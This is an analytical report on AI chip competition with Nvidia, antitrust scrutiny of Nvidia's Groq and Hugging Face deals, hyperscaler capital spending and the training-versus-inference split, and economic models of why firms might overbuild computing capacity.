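Rivals have a better chance with inference than with training, partly because inference needs fewer programs. Researchers who develop a model keep changing its code, whereas a finished model mostly repeats the same few operations. A handful of widely used serving programs, such as the open-source vLLM, handle these operations for many models, so an engineer who makes one of them fast on a new chip helps everyone who uses it on that chip.

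Second, the weights no longer change during inference, so the team can give the model the same questions on the old and new chips and compare the answers. In training, a small numerical error may affect every later step, and the team may notice only after weeks of computing. A failed chip can also halt a training run across thousands of others, but during inference it usually interrupts only the requests it was handling.

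The third reason is that buyers can compare chips by one number, the cost per token at an acceptable speed. Customers have no reason to care which chip produced an answer if they get the same answer just as quickly. A chip that rents for $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, or 83 cents per million. A chip that is 20% slower but rents for $2 an hour produces a million tokens for 69 cents.

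Large AI developers already move inference between chips. Microsoft's Maia 200 runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. But even with fixed weights, a team has to test and maintain the model on each kind of chip it uses. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that a fault in the TPU compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had sometimes caused Claude to drop the most probable next word. Its engineers needed weeks to separate this fault from two others that had degraded Claude's answers at the same time.

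New models also arrive often, with designs that need new kernels, and people expect to run them on the day of release. The largest models need many connected chips for inference as well as training, so a rival that focuses on inference still has to compete with Nvidia's racks. A company that rents out computing cannot choose its customers' software, and a customer with existing CUDA code wants Nvidia's chips even if other chips would run it more cheaply after a rewrite.

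Huang argued on the August call that chips from other designers often serve only inference, and only in one cloud, while Nvidia's serve every stage of AI development. This flexibility is worth money when demand varies. For example, if a GPU costs $3 an hour and works 22 hours a day because its owner uses it for training at night, each useful hour costs $3.27. If an inference-only chip costs $2 an hour but has only 15 hours of work a day, each useful hour costs $3.20, so it is barely cheaper. The argument is weaker against Trainium and TPUs, which can also train models, as Google does with Gemini on TPUs.

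### The alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs

Google's TPU saves time and energy by reading memory less often. Its core is a grid of simple units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Numbers pass from one unit to the next, so the chip can use each number many times after reading it once. A grid of 256 by 256 units performs 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle. Ironwood, the TPU Google introduced in 2025, has 192 gigabytes of memory, and up to 9,216 of these chips can work together in one installation. The design loses some flexibility because work that does not fit the grid leaves many units idle.

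Amazon's Trainium also relies on large grids of multipliers. By December 2025 Amazon had deployed more than a million Trainium processors, and Tom's Hardware lists OpenAI as a customer for two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The next version, Trainium4, will support Nvidia's NVLink connection, so that data centres can combine the two companies' chips. Nvidia could then earn money from some machines that use Amazon's processors instead of its own. Amazon also still buys GPUs, and agreed in August 2026 to deploy another two million by mid-2028.

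AMD's accelerators are the closest substitutes for Nvidia's because they are also GPUs sold on the open market. AMD's software, ROCm, is largely open source and similar enough to Nvidia's CUDA that programmers can convert much of their code. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years and received the right to buy AMD shares cheaply as it met certain targets. The shares amount to a discount, which makes it harder to tell how attractive the chips were on price and performance alone.

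When a large company designs a chip with Broadcom, the company chooses which calculations to optimize the chip for, while Broadcom designs the connections, memory links and packaging and manages production. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $8.4 billion in the quarter to early 2026, and it expected more than $100 billion in 2027. Its six confirmed customers include Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI plans to deploy ten gigawatts of these chips. In August 2026, an analyst on Nvidia's earnings call said OpenAI had described its Jalapeño chip as better than Nvidia's Blackwell. Custom chips may have a cost advantage of up to 65% over conventional GPUs for large-scale inference, according to Tom's Hardware, but only a company with a very large and steady workload can spread the design costs widely enough to benefit.

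Groq and Cerebras, two inference specialists, focus on a different limit, which is how fast a chip can read a model's weights from memory. A chip has to read all the weights the model uses to generate each token. If those weights take up 70 gigabytes and the memory supplies about 7 terabytes a second, as Ironwood's does, one chip can generate at most about 100 tokens a second for a single user. Each reading of the weights can serve many users at once, which keeps the cost per token low but doesn't raise the maximum speed for any one user.

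Groq and Cerebras keep the weights in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster but takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first chip held only 230 megabytes, so the same model would need more than 300 chips. Cerebras makes each processor from almost an entire wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fit on two. These designs also avoid the scarce high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that most other AI chips need. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, reportedly for more than $10 billion. This is small compared with OpenAI's plans for other chips, which fits the view that very fast answers are a premium service.

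When Google and Amazon rent their chips to outsiders, smaller buyers get an alternative to Nvidia without designing their own. Meta, which has its own chips, also entered talks in February 2026 about using billions of dollars' worth of Google's TPUs. But a customer that writes software for TPUs comes to depend on Google's cloud instead of Nvidia, at least until TPUs are widely on sale. Google also has to decide whether to give scarce chips to customers or to its own products, some of which compete with those customers' products. Outside sales therefore limit Nvidia's prices most when Google and Amazon have more chips than they need themselves.

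### The Groq licence and the Hugging Face purchase

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology. It also hired Groq's top executives but did not buy the company. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still offer the technology to others and run its own cloud service. Eight months later, Nvidia had a rack of Groq's chips, the Groq 3 LPX, in full production.

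The deal can be seen as an efficiency gain because it combined complementary products. GPUs produce tokens cheaply for many users at once, while Groq's chips produce them very quickly for a few. Nvidia says its new rack generates tokens nearly four times as fast as the next best alternative. Huang told analysts that the rack also has much lower throughput and a higher cost per token, so he expects it to serve expensive, high-speed services while the vast majority of data centres use only Vera Rubin. Groq could hardly have connected its chips to Nvidia's racks, or reached so many customers so soon, without some kind of deal.

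The competing interpretation is that Nvidia paid to remove a rival. Groq's chip didn't need the memory and packaging that Nvidia had bought up, and the people most likely to develop it into a larger threat now work for Nvidia. A dominant company can afford to pay more for an entrant than anyone else. Suppose Nvidia would earn $100 billion without competition from Groq, while with it Nvidia would earn $70 billion and Groq $10 billion. Groq would be worth $10 billion as an independent company but up to $30 billion to Nvidia. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made a similar argument about patents in 1982.

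Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months before its deal with Nvidia. The high price could mean that Nvidia paid to remove a competitor, but Nvidia might also value Groq's technology more than investors did because it can sell that technology to far more customers. Removing one entrant protects Nvidia less if Cerebras and others remain, and a large payout may encourage more people to start chip companies.

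If Nvidia, with 70% of the market, bought a rival with 0.5%, the HHI would rise by only 70 points, too few to trigger a presumption of harm. However, the US merger guidelines also cover deals that entrench a dominant company or eliminate a potential competitor, so buying even a small company can raise serious concerns.

In September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data and makes tools that help them run models on different chips. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, puts the price at $12.93 billion and the number of users at more than 18 million. He promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that developers would not need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Nvidia's money could pay for better infrastructure at Hugging Face, and Nvidia gains when more people use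 open models, as long as most of those models run on its GPUs.

That last condition also gives Nvidia a motive to favour itself. Nvidia could keep the website open to all and still make its own chips the default choice, or release fast code for them months before code for AMD's. It might also learn before its rivals which models and chips developers are choosing. A general promise of openness does not clearly rule out any of this. The promise would bind Nvidia more firmly if a regulator made it a condition of approval.

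### Competition inquiries

The US Department of Justice is looking at both deals. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes questions about whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia declined to comment and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. In September 2026 the press reported that officials were examining whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. US law requires companies to notify the authorities before most large acquisitions, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not count as an acquisition.

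These questions add to an investigation of Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and its sales methods, including whether it pressured buyers. When the investigation became public in 2024, Nvidia said it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. To prove otherwise, investigators would need evidence of threats or penalties, such as slower deliveries to a customer who also bought from AMD.

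The best-documented case in the European Union is the European Commission's review of Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among GPUs. The Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024. It thought Nvidia probably dominated the market for data centre GPUs, but found that customers had other software to choose from. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review such a small deal. Nvidia has also told investors that European regulators have asked about its GPU sales, its allocation of scarce supply and its investments in AI companies. Such requests can come well before any formal accusation, and many never lead to one.

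France's competition authority has gone further and opened its own case, which became public with a raid in 2023. In July 2026 it said the investigation was almost complete, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The authority has said little about the exact allegations, but its 2024 opinion on generative AI raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. If it found an abuse, it could impose a fine or order a change in conduct. An order about contracts could take effect quickly, but customers would still need years to move their software off CUDA.

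China's antitrust case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking business Nvidia uses in its racks. The Chinese regulator approved the purchase in 2020 on condition that Nvidia continue to supply Chinese customers on fair terms and not force them to buy its products together. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law, but did not explain which conduct had done so. Nvidia said it complies with the law in all respects. By then, US export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of US chip companies as part of a trade deal.

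## How much capacity is being bought, and how much of it is for inference?

Combined capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, Nvidia's largest customers, was $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected these figures in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* to estimate how much AI will add to economic growth. The 2026 forecast equals 2.4% of US economic output, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s. The 2.4% figure is approximate because the companies also build outside the United States.

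The table sets these figures, in billions of dollars, beside the guidance that four of the companies gave in October 2026.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October | 2027, estimate in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
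| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | no October results | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the October guidance, whose midpoint of $730 billion is $40 billion above the June forecast for the same four companies. Amazon and Alphabet account for all of the net increase. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because some capacity from other companies arrived late. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. To reach their guidance, they would have to spend another $205–225 billion by the end of December.

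None of the four gave a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta declined to give an outlook but said it would keep investing heavily, according to 第一财经's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely.

Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for five companies from contracts, leases and recent growth. Their Amazon estimate includes an agreement to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, at $10–15 billion per gigawatt. That figure probably covers buildings and power but not processors, since Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at $60 billion. Their Oracle estimate assumes that spending keeps pace with forecast revenue. The Amazon and Oracle estimates will both be too high if customers delay their projects.

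### Why the totals differ

Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's ends in May. Microsoft's 2025 figure in the table therefore covers July 2024 to June 2025, but its 2026 forecast covers the calendar year. Comparing the two columns leaves out the second half of 2025, when Microsoft spent about $49 billion. Quarterly figures in the same paper imply that the five companies spent roughly $410 billion in calendar 2025. On that basis, the June forecast for 2026 was an increase of about 84%, not 98%. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives similar analysts' figures from the data service Visible Alpha: $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

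Leases cause another difference. Under a finance lease, a company rents an asset for so much of its life that the accounts treat the deal as a purchase. Microsoft's capital expenditure for the quarter to September 2026 was $45.2 billion in total but $39.4 billion in cash (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布"炸裂"业绩*, 2026). Amazon's finance chief gave $75.9 billion for the same quarter (陆, *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出"吓坏"华尔街*, 2026), whereas Fitzgerald adds finance leases and gets $78.7 billion. Amazon's total for 2025 is $132 billion in the table but $128 billion in D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), which probably subtracts Amazon's proceeds from selling equipment.

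Some capacity never appears in the buyer's capital expenditure. When Microsoft or Meta rents chips from CoreWeave, it records the rent as a running cost, and CoreWeave records the purchase of the chips. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four neoclouds and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, spent a further $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Oracle's figure leaves out chips that its customers buy and install in its data centres. Counting them would multiply Oracle's spending by an estimated 1.3 to 2 at the height of its expansion. Meta owns only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

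The totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for 65% of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter. The five companies' $155 billion in 2022 included warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers. If that kind of spending had stayed at its 2022 level, about $600 billion of the June forecast would be new spending. This is only a rough estimate of AI spending, because some of the 2022 money went into AI and the companies' other businesses have grown since.

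The companies have also promised to buy more than they spend in a year. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, up from $332 billion at the end of March, plus $152 billion in leases that had not begun and similar obligations. These cover several years and include energy and stock as well as data centres. They matter for overcapacity because a company can cut next year's budget more easily than it can cancel a signed contract.

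### What the money buys

Alphabet spent about 65% of its infrastructure money in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the other 35% on data centres, whose parts last seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, about three-quarters went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and conventional processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026).

A year earlier, Microsoft's spending was split roughly evenly between short-lived and long-lived assets (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Total spending was $34.9 billion then and is $45.2 billion now, which implies that short-lived purchases almost doubled, from $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and leases fell from $17 billion to $11 billion. The fall may be temporary, because Microsoft counts leases of large data centre sites as long-lived assets, and delays by outside suppliers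 may have pushed some of that spending into later quarters. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter (Sterling, 2026, *Bubble or Boom?*) and now expects to exceed that amount in the next one.

Higher prices have also raised spending totals without adding capacity. In April 2026, Meta raised its spending forecast for the year by $10 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive. Microsoft likewise mentioned higher memory and storage costs.

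Chip shipments avoid this problem. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (The Information, quoted in Parekh 2026, *AI*). Shipments would grow 61% in 2026 and 43% in 2027, and the 2026 growth would be slower than that of the large buyers' spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate it would install 2.3 million in a year, or 14% of JPMorgan's total for 2026.

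Chip counts understate how fast computing power is growing because they don't reflect improvements from one generation to the next. If the mix shifts towards custom chips, shipments could rise faster than either spending or computing power.

### What the buyers say the capacity is for

Amazon says that most of its 2026 spending is for AWS and that customers want the capacity. Two very large customers are OpenAI, with two gigawatts, and Anthropic, which has committed to secure up to five gigawatts of Trainium chips "to train and power" its models. Amazon's cloud capacity therefore supports both training and inference, and customers decide how much to use for each.

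In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet also gave customer demand as the main reason for its first 2026 budget. But it also runs AI models in its own products, including Search and YouTube, and trains Gemini. Google has agreed to supply several gigawatts of TPUs to customers for use outside its own data centres. Chips that Google makes for sale count as inventory, not capital expenditure, so they add to the world's AI capacity without raising Alphabet's investment figure.

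In October 2025, Microsoft described four uses for the capacity it is buying: demand for its Azure cloud, its own applications, research by its product teams, and replacement of old equipment. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company buys short-lived assets to match the length of customer contracts, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. This reduces the risk that a chip outlasts the contract that pays for it. Leases of up to 20 years may still run much longer than any customer's commitment.

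In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company is building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years with Muse, a personal AI agent that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up. Muse is expensive to run, but Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta also uses AI to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and it plans to sell access to its models to other businesses. Zuckerberg described training as a large fixed cost and said he wants to spread it over as much profitable inference as possible.

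Having several uses for the same chips protects Meta if one product fails. But its forecast for Muse depends on how much both efficiency and use grow. If Muse becomes ten times as efficient while use grows less than tenfold, it will need fewer chips than it does now, and Meta will have to find other uses for the rest.

Oracle builds mainly for outside customers, and the large AI contracts it signed in early 2026 mostly require the customer to pay for the chips in advance or to supply them. Under those contracts the customer bears more of the risk that chips go unused, but Oracle still has to recover the cost of the data centre.

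### Why the inference share is hard to measure

None of these companies regularly publishes how it divides its AI capacity between training and inference, and the split is hard to infer from the equipment because most of the chips can do both. DeepSeek, for example, moves machines from inference to research at night, and Meta tells investors that it can shift computing between its core business, new products and model training.

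Suppose a company needs 1,000 chips to answer users at the daytime peak. It uses them for inference 15 hours a day and for training the other nine. Measured in chip-hours, 63% of the capacity is for inference. But the company would have needed all 1,000 chips even if it trained nothing, so in that sense it bought 100% of the capacity for inference.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, although no user sees them. If a model makes eight attempts of 10,000 tokens each on a chip that generates 1,000 tokens a second, producing them takes 80 seconds. If adjusting the weights takes another ten seconds, inference occupies 89% of the chip's time in what the company would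 call a training run.

Developers also use large models to generate training examples for smaller ones, a method called distillation. Meta plans to do this with its most capable models. Generating the examples is inference, but the purpose is to train another model. When a developer's engineers use the company's own model to write code, an accountant might class the cost as research, even though the chips do the same work as they would for a paying customer.

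Rapid growth in chip purchases can lower the share of chips running inference, even if owners' plans for each chip never change, because some owners use their newest chips for training and move them to inference later. Suppose a company uses each chip for one year of training and then three years of inference. If it buys the same number each year, three-quarters of its chips run inference at any time. If its purchases double each year, the newest batch makes up eight-fifteenths of the total, so less than half of its chips run inference. In both cases, all of this year's spending goes to training, although the chips will spend most of their lives on inference.

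### Estimates of the inference share

The most direct measurements are several years old. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that inference accounted for about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning during one week in April of each year from 2019 to 2021. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta devoted roughly 70% of its AI power capacity to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments.

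Both studies draw on the companies' own data, which makes them better evidence than a chip seller's forecast. But they predate the spread of chatbots. At the time, Google and Meta mainly used inference to rank search results, posts and advertisements for billions of people. Those models cost much less to train than today's largest language models, so the old percentages may not apply to the chips the companies are buying now.

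Nvidia estimated in February 2024 that inference had accounted for about 40% of its data centre revenue over the previous year. The estimate covers many buyers and concerns spending on new chips rather than energy use. Nvidia did not explain how it reached the number. It cannot see everything its customers run, and it had an interest in showing that they were already earning money from finished models.

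Model developers seem to have used a smaller share for inference. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion, or a little under 30%, went to serving users. Most of the rest paid for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. OpenAI rented most of this capacity from Microsoft, which means much of what Microsoft counted as customer demand was OpenAI's research.

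These estimates run from under 30% to 70% and differ in date, company and unit of measurement. If equipment makes up about two-thirds of the four companies' 2026 guidance, as it does at Alphabet, they will spend roughly $490 billion on it. At the estimated shares, between $145 billion and $340 billion of that would go to inference, without subtracting spending on ordinary cloud servers. Since all the estimates date from 2024 or earlier, the share in 2026 could lie outside the range. Growth in users and AI agents would raise the share, while larger training runs and more reinforcement learning would lower the part that serves customers.

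## Why might a rational firm build more capacity than it needs?

Companies may build too many data centres because they overestimate how much computing their customers will want in several years' time, but they can also overbuild without misjudging demand. Since the 1970s economists have described how a company that calculates carefully can still build more than its customers require, and how an industry of such companies can build too much. A company may want to keep a rival out, or to improve its chances of winning a prize that others are also pursuing. It may profit by taking customers from companies that already serve them well. Even a company with no rivals may want spare chips, because running short costs it more than leaving some chips idle.

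### Building to keep a rival out

A company considering entering a market has to predict how the companies already there will respond. If they have plenty of capacity, they can keep selling in volume and leave the newcomer too little revenue to cover its costs. *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (Spence, 1977) argued that established companies can therefore deter entry by building enough capacity to make it unprofitable, and that some of this capacity may sit unused unless someone enters. Building capacity deters entry better than a warning does, partly because the company cannot undo it.

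Suppose the price of a unit of computing is 100 minus the number of units on sale. Each unit costs 30 in capacity and 10 to run. A rival must also pay 100 to enter the market. An established company that expects no rival builds capacity for 30 units, sells them at 70 each and makes a profit of 900.

If a rival appears, those 30 units will not keep it out. The rival's best choice is to add 15 units, which lowers the price to 55. It earns 225, or 125 after the cost of entry. The established company's profit falls to 450, the most it can earn if it lets the rival in.

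Now suppose the established company builds 40 units. The rival's best choice would then be to build only 10, which would bring the price to 50. It would earn 100, exactly the cost of entry, so it has no reason to enter. The established company sells all 40 units at 60 and earns 800. That is 100 less than it would earn as an unthreatened monopoly, but 350 more than it would earn by sharing the market.

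The rival stays out only if it believes the established company would keep running all 40 units after the rival entered. That belief is reasonable here, because the capacity is already paid for and each unit costs only 10 to run. If the rival produced 10 units, the established company would make the most profit by producing exactly 40.

*The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) analysed how an established company's investment shapes what an entrant expects, and it undercut Spence's argument for idle capacity. Suppose entry costs only 25. To make entry unprofitable, the established company would have to build 50 units and convince the rival that it would run them all. If the rival believed this and stayed away, the company would run only 45 units, leaving five idle, since running more would lower the price too far, and would earn 525. But if the rival entered anyway, the company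 would do best to run 40 units, and the rival would make a profit of 75. A rival that works this out will enter. Spence's outcome is therefore not what game theorists call subgame-perfect, because it relies on a threat that the company would not want to carry out when the time came.

The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give an example of Dixit's model in which an entry cost above 225 keeps the rival out even if the established company builds only its usual 30 units. If entry costs less than 100, no credible amount of capacity keeps the rival out, so the company builds 30 and shares the market. It builds extra capacity only when the entry cost is between those values, and it then uses all of that capacity. A data centre running at full capacity is therefore not evidence against preemption.

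Preemption also doesn't always mean over-investment. Customers in the example get 40 units instead of the 30 an unthreatened monopoly would sell, and at a lower price. The combined gains of customers and companies are 1,600 with preemption, 1,350 with an unthreatened monopoly and about 1,590 if the rival enters. The total is slightly higher with preemption than with entry because nobody pays the entry cost, although customers would prefer a second seller.

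Idle capacity can still deter entry under other conditions. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer showed in 1985 that an established company may hold idle capacity if the shape of demand leads it to sell more when a rival sells more, because it would then use the spare capacity if a rival entered. Allen, Kovenock and colleagues found in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (1995) that it may also do so when companies compete on price instead of quantity.

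Preemption, or building excess capacity to keep competitors out, seems to be less common in practice than in theory. Across 38 chemical industries, established companies rarely did this, and newcomers invested in much the same way. In 1945, however, a US appeals court held that the aluminium maker Alcoa had shut out competitors partly by always expanding ahead of demand.

### Spending to win a prize

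Companies may also overspend because they are competing for the same prize. In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock compared such contests to a lottery in which each player's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. If n equally strong companies compete for a fixed prize worth V and cannot recover what they spend, each keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, at which point it has spent V(n−1)/n².

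Four companies competing for a prize of $1,000 billion therefore spend $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion together. Another $1 billion beyond that would raise a company's chance of winning by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth about $1 billion. Each company has a one-in-four chance, so on average it wins $250 billion and keeps $62.5 billion after subtracting its spending.

If all four companies spent half as much, their chances of winning would not change and each would keep about $156 billion on average. But one company could then raise its spending to $249 billion, gain a 47% chance of winning and keep about $221 billion on average. The others have the same incentive, so the lower spending would not last. With more companies in the contest, each spends less but the total rises. Two companies would spend $250 billion each, or $500 billion in total, while ten would spend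 $90 billion each, or $900 billion.

The calculation is the same if the companies divide the market in proportion to their spending instead of one company winning all of it, except that each receives its share for certain.

If the prize is fixed, the companies as a group gain nothing from the $750 billion. A fixed prize fits a fight over existing income, such as search advertising, better than a new market that grows as models improve. Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, let the prize grow with total spending. Each company's spending then increases the prize its rivals might win but lowers their chances of winning it. In theory either effect could be stronger.

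In his example, scaled here to billions of dollars, total spending of $250 billion creates a prize of $500 billion, and the prize doubles each time spending quadruples. The companies' combined profit would be highest if they stopped at $250 billion, where another dollar of spending adds a dollar to the prize. Four competing companies spend about $766 billion instead, and the extra $516 billion enlarges the prize by only $375 billion, to $875 billion. About a third of the spending is therefore worthwhile, whereas none would be if the prize were fixed.

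Chung also found that companies spend too little when spending has only a weak effect on who wins. In Tullock's lottery, a company that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. If spending twice as much made it only about 19% more likely to win, the same four companies would spend about $98 billion, far less than the ideal $250 billion, because each would prefer to let the others pay to enlarge the prize. In Chung's example, overspending begins once doubling a company's spending raises its odds by more than about 41%.

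Whether AI spending is excessive therefore depends on how much the prize grows and how closely success follows spending, both of which are hard to observe. Some developers have built strong models cheaply, which suggests that success follows spending less closely than Tullock assumed. Chung's best level of spending counts only what the winner receives, so if users gain a great deal that companies cannot charge for, the best level for society would be above $250 billion. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, applies contest theory to AI spending in *The AI investment race*.

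### Taking customers from other companies

An industry can build too much even if no company in it wants to shut out a rival or win a race. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed that this tends to happen when a new company's entry raises total sales but reduces existing companies' sales, and prices are above the cost of supplying one more unit. The newcomer counts the sales it takes from others as part of its gain, although society gains little from them. Mankiw and Whinston call this the business-stealing effect.

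Suppose demand and costs are the same as in the preemption example, but any number of companies can enter at a cost of 56.25 each. With three companies, each sells 15 units at a price of 55. If a fourth enters, each sells 12 units at a price of 52. The fourth company earns 87.75 after its entry cost, so it has reason to enter. But nine of its 12 units replace sales by the other three. Customers value the three additional units at about 53.5 each, and supplying them costs 40 each, for a total gain of about 40. Since entry costs 56.25, society loses about 16 even though the fourth company makes a profit.

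Companies keep entering until entry is no longer profitable, by which point there are seven where three would have been best. In other versions of this market, 13 companies enter where five would be best, or 26 where eight would be best. Judging the harm by the number of surplus companies would overstate it. Having seven companies instead of three loses 7.8% of the total possible gain to customers and companies, while having 26 instead of eight loses only 3.8%.

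Each of the conditions that lead too many companies to enter can fail. If competition drives the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, the right number enters, because rivals earn no margin on the sales they lose to a newcomer. If a newcomer offers something different, it may create value that it cannot charge for, and then too few may enter. Too few may also enter if newcomers bring their rivals more business, which *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) confirms in a more general model.

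To tell which case applies, one has to find out how much total use grew when the newcomer entered, because its share of the business is weak evidence. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* took this approach with radio stations in 135 American metropolitan areas, estimating how listening and revenue changed with the number of stations. A similar study of AI would compare regions or periods with different numbers of cloud providers.

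An hour on a given Nvidia chip is much the same whoever owns it, so rental companies seem prone to business stealing. Model developers may be too, because training is a fixed cost. If several companies each pay to train models that users find interchangeable, much of that spending is duplicated. Users who care about the differences between the models gain more from having several.

### Insurance against running short

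A company with no competitors may still build more capacity than it expects to need. The reasoning comes from a textbook problem about a newspaper seller who must order papers before knowing how many people will buy them. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) applies it to decisions such as how many servers to allocate to a computing job. The best order covers demand with probability C_under/(C_under + C_over), where C_under is the cost of being one unit short and C_over is the cost of having one too many.

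Suppose a missing chip costs a company $30,000 a year in lost profit and an idle chip costs it $10,000. The formula gives 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, so the company should own enough chips to have a 75% chance of covering demand. One more chip would have a 25% chance of saving $30,000 and a 75% chance of wasting $10,000, so the expected gain and loss would both be $7,500.

If demand averages 1,000 chips and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300, the company should own about 1,200. On average, about a fifth of them will be idle. In a year when demand is 800, a third will be idle, and the company will appear to have overbuilt even though its decision was right given what it knew.

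The rule does not always favour building more than average demand. If an idle chip cost as much as a missing one, the best number would be 1,000. The best number also depends on how demand is distributed. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of needing 500 chips and a 10% chance of needing 5,000. Average demand is 950, but the company should own only 500, because each chip beyond that has a one in ten chance of being useful. A missing chip would have to cost more than nine times as much as an idle one to justify building for 5,000. This matters for AI because some forecasts rely on a small chance of enormous demand.

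### Executives' statements and the prisoner's dilemma

Several executives have made a version of the insurance argument. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of over-investing. He added that surplus infrastructure would still be useful elsewhere in the business, which lowers the cost of an idle chip in the formula. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly. Pichai sounded more cautious about the industry as a whole in November 2025, when he told the BBC that the boom contained "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if a bubble burst (Goswami 2026, *The AI Investment Cycle*).

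These statements give a direction but no numbers, and they come from people who have to defend their budgets to investors. They also don't explain why a shortage would be so expensive. A company loses some sales if customers have to wait a few months for computing. It loses much more if they move permanently to a rival, a risk that exists only where there is competition. Zuckerberg was mostly worried about the second kind of loss, because he feared that Meta would be poorly positioned if very advanced AI arrived early.

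David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital attributes the pace of AI spending to rivalry in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. He argues that if there were only one AI company in the world, and it knew AI would matter as much as the internet, it would build slowly. It would wait for revenue, see how liquid cooling worked and adjust its designs before committing to several years of construction. Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot wait because each has a cloud business to defend, and each responds when another spends more. Cahn therefore sees the dispute about capital expenditure as one about speed, and he thinks people who expect the most from AI have good reason to worry that today's data centres will not suit tomorrow's models.

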